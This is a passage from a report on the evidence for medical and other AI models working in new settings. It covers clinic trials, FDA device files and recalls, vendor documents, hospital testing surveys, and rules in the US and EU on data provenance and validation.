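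Testers can remove the obvious cues, but they can't easily tell whether others remain. Similarly, photoacoustic scans still had differences after correction that a model could use but no person could see. A trial in a working clinic largely avoids this problem because the model receives the same kind of records during the trial as afterwards.

### A tool adapted to clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health is a network of clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the network's AI Consult tool, which sends a visit's notes to GPT-4o as the clinician writes them. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge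 a red alert but can reject its advice.

Agweyu and Mwaniki's safety review covers an earlier version from 2024. Physicians judged that 99% of 1,469 replies fitted local guidelines, but they found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had adopted at least part of that advice in 67 cases. Some errors came from missing local context, which shows why local adaptation matters. The model flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also expanded "FGC", which clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Penda's own audit of 100 replies had found none that were harmful. At a rate of 7.8%, it would have found about eight, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

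Korom and colleagues studied a version in which Penda gave the model Kenyan guidelines, information on local diseases and the clinics' own protocols. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. During the first month, staff used clinicians' feedback to keep the tool from recommending tests the clinics did not offer. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

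In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

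The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. A clinic that installed the same software without this effort might not get the same result.

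The study's raters judged clinicians' notes rather than patients, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some care may have looked better than it was. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better. This difference could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also an unreliable guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

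Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 Penda patients, using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

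Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians' notes improved, and the odds that a clinician recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher with the tool. Better notes may not reliably indicate better health, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since its designers chose its size expecting the tool to halve the failure rate. The result makes a large benefit at these clinics unlikely.

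### Chatbots that interview patients

Two other trials tested chatbots that question patients before an appointment, which could recover some of the details that users in the UK study left out. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese health centres to see a specialist with or without a prior interview by PreA, a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA's report and 4.41 minutes without it. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) notes that these figures exclude the time patients spent with the chatbot, and that the trial did not check diagnoses against a reliable standard.

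Basu also describes a simulation, run before the trial, in which the developers trained another version on conversations from local clinics. That version copied the clinics' shortcomings, offering no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failing to suggest a needed test in 39%. Even local data can therefore be unsuitable if they record poor care. Penda avoided this risk by adapting its tool with guidelines and protocols instead of training it on past visits.

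In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. However, doctors received the list before the appointment, and the final diagnosis came from the patients' medical records, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnoses the researchers used to score it.

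The AMIE study had no control group, and a doctor watched every conversation. It also excluded people with emergencies or mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. Raters who did not know the source of each treatment plan found doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, a weakness that testing diagnosis alone would not have revealed.

### What trials are too slow or too small to show

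An accuracy study can establish that a model's advice is correct, but establishing whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice requires a study with users, which takes much longer. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. By contrast, *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, published in October 2026, tested models' written answers about a chest deformity in children and included Claude Opus 5, released that July. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, found that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to written questions about breathing problems. All three still made major safety errors, and the paper does not present its results as evidence that patients can safely use the models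 unsupervised. A buyer therefore has to choose between recent evidence about models' written answers and older evidence about how patients use them.

Penda designed AI Consult so that a newer model could replace GPT-4o without changes to the rest of the tool. A stronger model might well give better advice, but it could also issue more or fewer red alerts, and Penda had found that clinicians may ignore alerts that appear too often. Anyone who relied on the 2025 trial after such a change would be applying its result to a system it did not test.

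Repeating the trial for each new model would be expensive. Running GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, but the researchers also had to phone patients on days 3 and 14 and pay for doctors to review possible treatment failures. Bielick and colleagues point out that the hospitals with the most vulnerable patients are often the least able to afford local testing. They suggest that similar institutions pool their data, especially for rare conditions.

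Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious harm from the tool, but they cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death would take more than 100,000 patients. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a trial with about 4,700 patients in the tool group would have a 63% chance of including no such case. Penda, with 400,000 visits a year, could expect about 40 cases a year.

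## Device files, model documentation and hospital surveys

Few systems get a trial like Penda's, or tests at several hospitals like those of Epic's sepsis model. To learn how often anyone tests the rest, researchers have reviewed regulators' files and vendors' documents and surveyed hospitals. Their counts are easy to misread, because when a device's public file names no study site, the maker may have tested it at ten hospitals without listing them, or may never have tested it on patients. Even when the file names a site, the test there may have been poor.

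### What the FDA publishes about AI devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the US, including software that reads scans or heart traces. It publishes a list of devices that use AI, with summaries of the evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for the 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023:

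| Information | Share of devices whose summary included it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Study sites | 18.4% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 6.2% |
| Participants' demographics | 4.5% |

A hospital could have compared its own patients with those in the maker's test for only 31 of the 691 devices. The tests with published numbers were often small, with a median of 300 participants and four sites. If 30 of 300 people have a disease and the device detects 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 74% and 97%. Makers can narrow that range by adding more people with the disease, but the mix of patients then no longer resembles what a clinic will see.

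In their summaries, makers reported a check for bias between patient groups for 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

These percentages measure reporting, so they don't show how many makers skipped a test. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that, using 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices, and for 24.1% they stated that there had been none. For the other 19.9%, the public files don't make clear whether there was one. So between 24% and 44% of the devices reached the market without a clinical study.

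Some of those devices may not have needed one. About a quarter of the 903 combine software with hardware such as a scanner, and an engineer can check whether a scanner's software sharpens images by scanning a test object. This check is much less informative for a program that looks for disease.

Even the devices with a clinical study may have a weak one, and the files often lack the detail needed to judge it. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study, 259 had no stated study design, 193 had a retrospective study, and only 12 had a randomised trial. A retrospective study uses old records, so it can measure accuracy well but can't show what doctors do with the output.

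Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence, but could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, and a maker may run a trial without mentioning it there.

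Some of the other 1,323 devices have been studied. Abulibdeh and colleagues report peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices, whereas Lin and colleagues found them for 272 devices on their shorter list. The 12 appear to be publications of registered trials, while Lin's team counted any paper that analysed a device's performance. So a fair number of devices have some published evidence of accuracy, but almost none have published evidence that patients do better.

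### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

The files are thin partly because US law seldom requires a new clinical study. Of the 691 devices in Lin's review, 668 came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Novel and high-risk devices go through stricter routes.

A 510(k) clearance relies on evidence about one device to support claims about another. Suppose company A runs tests at four hospitals on a program that flags bleeding on brain scans. Company B then shows that its program is equivalent to A's, and company C shows that its program is equivalent to B's. C's file may contain no results from patients, so a hospital that wants to know which patients the claim rests on has to go back to A's file. Small differences can also add up. If reviewers accept a loss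 of two percentage points in sensitivity as immaterial at each step, five steps could lower sensitivity by ten points without anyone having approved a drop that large.

Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, calls this daisy-chaining and warns that it can quickly become difficult to work out why the FDA accepted a device as equivalent. AI devices also form these chains. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 had 141 different main predicates, 137 of which had also been cleared through 510(k).

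Fifty of the 141 predicates did not use AI. Evidence about them is of limited help in assessing an AI device, because a program that learned from data can fail in ways that one with fixed rules cannot, for example by recognising the scanner instead of the disease. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

Two products cleared for the same job may also give different measurements. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate (an earlier device), not that current products give comparable measurements or benefit patients. A hospital that switches between cleared products may therefore need to recheck its cut-offs.

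### Evidence that only the regulator sees

Defenders of the system can reply that the FDA sees much more than it publishes. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that a submission can include clinical and laboratory studies, software tests and security documents, and that the choice of predicate helps determine what the maker must supply. Lin and colleagues accept that the summaries may omit data the FDA received. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, since the agency can also monitor devices in non-public ways.

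This is a good answer to the claim that more than half of devices had no known sample size, because the FDA may have known it. It is weaker for the 218 devices whose makers stated that they had done no clinical study, and it doesn't help buyers. A reviewer at the FDA compares the evidence with the use the maker describes, but only the hospital knows its own patients, machines and staff well enough to compare them with those in the tests. If the file leaves out the study sites, the hospital doesn't have the information it needs to spot a mismatch.

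### Whether untested devices fail more often

If missing studies let bad devices through, devices without studies should have more problems later. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them (6.3%). Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies.

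A newer study makes the link between recalls and missing validation look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with both hardware and software, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the difference.

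Hardware mattered more. Devices that combined software with hardware had 4.45 times the hazard of recall (roughly, the rate of recall over time) of software alone. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the maker, the medical specialty and the year of clearance but not for hardware, so their estimate may partly reflect that devices with hardware have more parts that can break. Lin and colleagues list some recalls for faults that testing the AI at a second hospital would not have prevented, such as a weak battery, a probe handle that might crack and grease that left marks on head scans.

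Recalls are a poor measure of transfer failures. Lee and colleagues class 109 of the 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors, but this category does not distinguish a program used on the wrong patients from one with an ordinary bug. Ren and colleagues found that the most frequently reported problems with recalled devices concerned usage, including use that the maker had not expected. They suggest that some of these problems arise in settings unlike the original one, though their data do not show how many. Recalls also miss any device that has become less accurate on new patients without anyone noticing.

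### Vendors' documents

Buyers of models that come with a hospital's record system rely heavily on the vendor's own documents. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) merged 15 published guidelines into a list of 220 items that a developer should report. They then compared this list with Epic's documents, called model briefs, for 12 of its most widely used models. The median brief contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and the best contained 47%.

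A score of 39% sounds worse than it is. Only one guideline asks for each of 77 of the items, and the list includes 28 different measures of performance, which no developer would report in full. Without those measures the median is 43%. It is more useful to look at which items were missing:

| Item | Briefs that included it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the predicted outcome | 12 of 12 |
| Intended clinical use | 12 of 12 |
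| AUROC | 12 of 12 |
| External validation | 4 of 12 |
| Accuracy for separate groups of patients | 4 of 12 |
| How the outcome labels were produced | 3 of 11 |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 |
| Confidence intervals | 0 of 12 |

The briefs explained what each model was for but gave weaker information about whether it would work elsewhere. The item on outcome labels is the most relevant to provenance failures. All 12 briefs defined the outcome, including the one for sepsis, but Epic's sepsis label depended on billing codes and on when doctors intervened. A brief can therefore get full credit for defining the outcome even if readers cannot tell from it that the label is a proxy.

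After the researchers shared their results, Epic added confidence intervals and details on missing data to its briefs. This was fairly easy to do, because a company can calculate a confidence interval from results it already has. If a brief doesn't report an external validation, it may have been left out of the document, or nobody may have done one, in which case a new study is needed.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* audited 14 medical AI products from several companies and found a similar pattern. The products' public documents earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points for transparency. They described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but gave the source of the training data for five, the collection dates for three and the instruments used for two. Most buyers could not have checked from these documents whether the makers had trained the software on scans from machines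 like their own.

### Published studies and the results they leave out

Buyers can also look for independent studies. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products, though 135 of the products had only one study each. Of the 545 studies, 392 reported how many patients were in each group by sex, age, race or ethnicity, but only 77 also reported the product's performance in each group. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-sponsored studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

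Walston and colleagues calculate how much a good overall score can hide. Let S be a product's overall sensitivity, and x the share of the people with the disease who belong to some group. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to that group. Its sensitivity is then:

S(min) = 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x

For one chest X-ray product, average sensitivity across the studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. If women also made up 47% of those with disease, and the product detected every case in men, its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. By the same reasoning, sensitivity for a group that makes up 14% of patients could have been zero. Nothing suggests that the product is near these limits, but a reader who has only the overall figure can't rule them out.

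Publishing more subgroup results would not fully solve this, because many studies are too small to give reliable ones. For a tuberculosis test in a population where a tenth of people have the disease, Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. By their calculation, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small to compare men and women. If researchers had published separate results for each sex from those datasets, an auditor would have counted the comparison as done, even though it might have been badly misleading.

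*Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) reports that only 3.7% of machine-learning papers in nine leading medical informatics journals included external validation. The figure comes from an automated count of papers with phrases such as "external validation" or "external dataset" in the title, abstract or keywords. This method would miss a paper that mentioned testing at a second hospital only in the main text, and would include one that merely discussed external validation. The trend over time is probably more reliable than the 3.7% figure, and 232 of the 239 papers found came from the last five years.

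### Local testing by hospitals

A hospital can test a model on its own patients, whatever the vendor has done. The best figures on how many hospitals do this come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the chief information officer usually answers.

Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that among the 65% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, likewise wrote that fewer than half had checked for bias. A reader could easily conclude that the other hospitals had tested nothing. A federal analysis of the same survey by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation,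 and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, shows why that would be a mistake:

| What hospitals checked | At least a few models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

The lower figures in the news reports match the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Nearly three quarters of hospitals had tested at least a few models for bias. The share that tested any models barely changed between the two years, so the improvement came mainly from hospitals testing more of their models. The share that tested all or most models matters more to patients, because a hospital that has tested two models out of 20 may well use one of the other 18 in a patient's care.

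Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, give slightly lower figures for 2024, with 66% of hospitals checking accuracy for most or all models. They used the same survey but included hospitals whose models were not built into the record system, which probably explains the difference. For most or all of their models, 47% of hospitals checked accuracy, bias and post-implementation performance, and 33% consistently did none of these.

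In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. If the 15% and the 82% that had tested at least a few models for accuracy are shares of the same total, as seems likely, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect a change in who answered or how they understood the question. Still, a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model would struggle to find out what the model's training data measured.

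### What counts as a test in the surveys

The survey records whether a hospital tested its models, but not how well. A hospital could truthfully answer that it had checked accuracy even if its test of Epic's first sepsis model included scores from after treatment had begun, or if it had reused a vendor's faulty label in its own test.

The definition of "local" is also loose. The question covers tests on data from the hospital or its health system, so a small hospital may be able to count a test on patients at its system's main site as local. Accuracy at one hospital can be a poor guide to accuracy at another in the same network, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model.

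The survey's response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The researchers gave extra weight to the types of hospital that answered less often, such as small ones. This doesn't correct the figures if hospitals that test their models were also more likely to reply. For that reason, and because the definition of a test was loose, the figures are more likely to overstate good local testing than to understate it.

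Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Independent hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI (37% did in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems), but those that do often have the fewest people to check it.

These surveys cover only hospitals, so they don't show how often lenders, insurers or shops test their models. Chang and colleagues mention that best practice in financial services is for front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each to act as a line of defence against bad models, but this doesn't show how many firms follow it.

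### More use, and a different kind of AI

Hospitals have since adopted AI much more widely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. 77% used generative AI (AI that writes text), more than double the share in 2024. The most common application, used by 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes.

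The 2024 questions about local testing concerned predictive models, so the answers do not show whether hospitals had checked their generative tools. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did not consistently check their predictive models already used generative AI in 2024. Experience with checking predictive models may not help much with generative ones. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but checking a drafted note requires knowing what the patient and clinician said.

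## What rules, standards and safety cases require

Most of the gaps that auditors found in device files and vendors' documents broke no rule. Four questions help to establish what laws, guidance and standards do demand:

- Must anyone record where the data came from?
- Must anyone compare the data with the setting where the system will be used?
- Must anyone test the system in that setting?
- Must anyone act when conditions change?

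The legal force of each text matters as much as its wording. Authorities can punish a company that breaks a law or regulation. Guidance describes what officials would like to see, but companies are usually free to do something else. Research standards have no force unless a journal, funder or buyer requires them.

### FDA guidance on medical devices

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is a draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency recommends that makers explain where and how they collected their data, how they decided the right answer for each case, and how well the data represent the patients and equipment the device is meant for. It also wants test data to be independent of training data. It does not expect a test at every hospital that might buy the device, and it asks for a plan to monitor accuracy after sale mainly from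 makers that rely on monitoring to control a risk. In its guidance agenda, the FDA put the final version on the "B-list" of documents to publish if resources allow.

A second document, first issued in December 2024, covers changes to a device after sale. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to August 18, 2025. Makers often want to retrain a model on new data, and a significant change would normally need a new application. The guidance lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes the plan as a statement of what the maker will change and how it will assess the result. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

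Suppose a company sells a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program every year on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed test set is at least 90%. The guidance is voluntary, but an authorised plan becomes part of the terms on which the company may sell the device, so releasing a version with 88% sensitivity would breach those terms.

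The plan covers changes the maker chooses to make to its own product. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces noisier images, the program has not changed, and the plan does not require anyone to detect the difference unless the maker included monitoring in it. A plan can allow versions adapted to particular clinics, which would address some transfer failures, but only if the maker proposes them.

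### Information supplied with hospital prediction tools

Many prediction models in hospital record systems never go through the FDA's device review. A different federal rule, HTI-1, covered them. It was finalised in late 2023 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software. Hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the rule required developers of certified software to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied.

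According to the law firm Covington (2026), the attributes covered the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation, among other things. One of the 31 described how relevant the training data were to the setting where the tool would be used, which is almost word for word the second of the four questions. Others covered results on local data and the developer's plans for monitoring and updates.

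HTI-1 was a rule about disclosure, though, and a developer could comply by stating that no information on external validation was available. None of the 31 attributes specifically covered how developers produced the outcome labels, so even a complete set of attributes for Epic's first sepsis model might not have revealed the problem with its label. HTI-1 also required developers to apply risk management to their tools, but it didn't set a minimum accuracy.

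ONC has withdrawn both the source attributes and the risk management requirement in a rule called HTI-5, effective December 28, 2026 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 in the final rule, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes as significantly scaled back. The final rule still cut AI disclosure, although a large majority of the public comments on that cut opposed it.

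ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance was expensive and discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. But tools outside the FDA's review would then be covered only by the discrimination rule, which does not apply to a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

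### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding wording on data of any law considered here. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people for credit, price life and health insurance, recognise faces at a distance or sort emergency patients by urgency. Software that values houses or forecasts a shop's sales is not classed as high-risk, so these duties would not have applied to Zillow's pricing model.

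Article 10 requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed) to manage its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. The provider must address where the data came from, how they were collected, labelled and cleaned, and what gaps they have. It must also state what it assumes the data measure and represent. The developer of the software that chose patients for extra care would have had to write something like "we assume that the cost of care represents the need for it". A reviewer could then have asked whether that was true for Black patients.

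The fourth paragraph of the article deals with transfer. Data sets must take into account the features particular to the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Each adjective covers a different sort of mismatch:

- **Geographical:** a lender uses a model built on German borrowers to score applicants in Portugal.
- **Contextual:** a family doctor uses a tool that its developers tested on referral patients.
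- **Behavioural:** customers learn which answers raise their score and start to give them.
- **Functional:** an insurer uses a score built to plan nursing visits to set premiums.

The examples are illustrations, since the Act does not define the four terms. The duty applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and the provider writes the statement of purpose. It is unclear whether a provider that describes its product as a tool for emergency departments in the EU needs data from all 27 member states. Technical standards should help settle such questions. Article 42 gives providers an incentive to gather suitable data, because authorities will presume that a system meets the fourth paragraph if its provider trained and tested it on data from the intended setting.

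The Act does not require a test at each place of use. Providers must test before sale and may do so in real-world conditions. Organisations that use a system must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If these duties worked as intended, a hospital that noticed a fall in accuracy would report it, and the provider would receive any similar reports from other hospitals.

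None of the high-risk duties applies yet. A November 2025 proposal was to delay the start date for systems such as loan assessment from August 2026 to December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). The amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the final dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. According to the same article, lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties began.

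The delay also leaves more systems exempt, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A dataset shift is not a design change, so a credit model on sale in 2027 could remain exempt even if changes in its applicants made it less accurate.

One change in the same amendments may make bad proxy labels easier to find. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments widen the legal basis for companies to process certain data to detect bias. Researchers could detect the bias in the cost model only because they knew each patient's race, and European companies are often wary of holding such data.

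### Guidance for banks, and an older rule on credit scores

In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC told US banks that developers should be able to demonstrate that their data were suitable for the model. Banks were to track any data that did not represent their portfolio so that users knew the limits, and any proxies had to be "carefully identified, justified, and documented". The agencies also warned that a sound model could become risky outside the environment it was designed for. This could happen deliberately, when a bank applied an old model to a new product, or unintentionally, when customers or markets changed.

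In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this text with a shorter one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps the main ideas in weaker language. For example, testing "may include" a critical assessment of the data's quality and relevance. It drops the sentence on proxies. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider additional analysis and review its controls. Banks should monitor whether a model still performs as expected as products, clients or markets change, and may need to adjust or rebuild it if it does not. For models bought from a vendor, sound practice includes understanding the development data, although the supervisors accept that vendors may not hand over the data.

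The lender described earlier built its model on salaried branch customers and then opened a website. Under the 2011 text, its staff should have recorded that the data did not represent self-employed applicants. Under the 2026 text, they should consider further analysis before they extend the model to the website. Staff following either text would have asked whether the data suited the website's applicants, but many lenders would have no reason to ask, because the 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under it, supervisors will also not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

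OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, lists a 1997 examiner guide on credit scoring models among the other documents withdrawn at the same time. The bulletin confirms that the new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). American Banker reported that this left bankers to settle many of their concerns about AI themselves. Later in the year, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners review such systems. Its sixteen components include data governance, testing and performance monitoring, but the framework offers considerations for examiners and does not set out duties for banks.

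The strongest US requirement for local testing is in Regulation B, a much older and narrower rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It restricts how lenders may use an applicant's age. A lender may score age only if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The system must be based on data on people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period, and the lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it to maintain its accuracy. A lender may buy a system built on other lenders' customers, but if it could not validate the system on its own loans during development, it must do so once it has made enough loans. If the system fails that test, the lender may no longer use it to score age.

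This rule addresses the last two questions better than any of the texts on AI. It requires the organisation that has the outcomes to revalidate once there are enough of them to test, and it attaches a consequence to failure. But even a diligent revalidation shows little about the applicants a lender refused, and the rule doesn't impose these conditions on a lender that leaves age out of its score.

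### Research standards that ask about applicability

Medical researchers have written standards that address the fit between data and use more directly than most laws do. *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Authors should describe the source of their data, explain why they chose it and how representative it is, and give the dates, the type of setting, and the number and location of the centres. If they test an existing model, they should show how the new patients compare with those in the development data. Readers can then reasonably judge whether a result is likely to hold elsewhere.

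The checklist covers reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item even if its dataset is poor. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the study itself. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Assessors rate the quality of the work and also whether its participants and data sources, predictors, and outcome apply to their own question.

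Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a sepsis model suits the emergency department of a small town hospital. She first writes down the intended patients, the inputs available there and the outcome that matters. Then she reads an evaluation of the model:

1. The study covered inpatients at a referral centre, so she has high concern about the participants.
2. The model relies on a blood test that the small hospital seldom orders before a doctor suspects sepsis, so she has high concern about the predictors.
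3. The researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, so she has high concern about the outcome.

The study may still have been excellent research with a low risk of bias. PROBAST+AI rates risk of bias and applicability separately, so the assessor can conclude that the result is sound but that she shouldn't rely on it. Applicability depends on where the result will be used, so another assessor, at a large referral centre, could reasonably have less concern about the same paper.

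*STANDING Together* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) starts earlier, with the datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations. People who publish a health dataset should explain why and how it was collected, who is in it, who is missing and what biases they know of. People who use the dataset should identify the groups at risk of harm in the intended setting, check how well the model performs for them and report any mismatch. The chest X-rays of small children that COVID-19 researchers used as a comparison group would have been much harder to misuse if the dataset had included this information.

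All three standards apply mainly to published research, and they do not oblige a hospital to test a model or monitor it after installation.

### How an assurance case handles data

An assurance case, or safety case, turns the four questions into steps in an argument. Its writers state a claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe for this use", divide it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. They also record the assumptions and context on which the argument depends. The railway, nuclear and military aviation industries have used such cases for decades.

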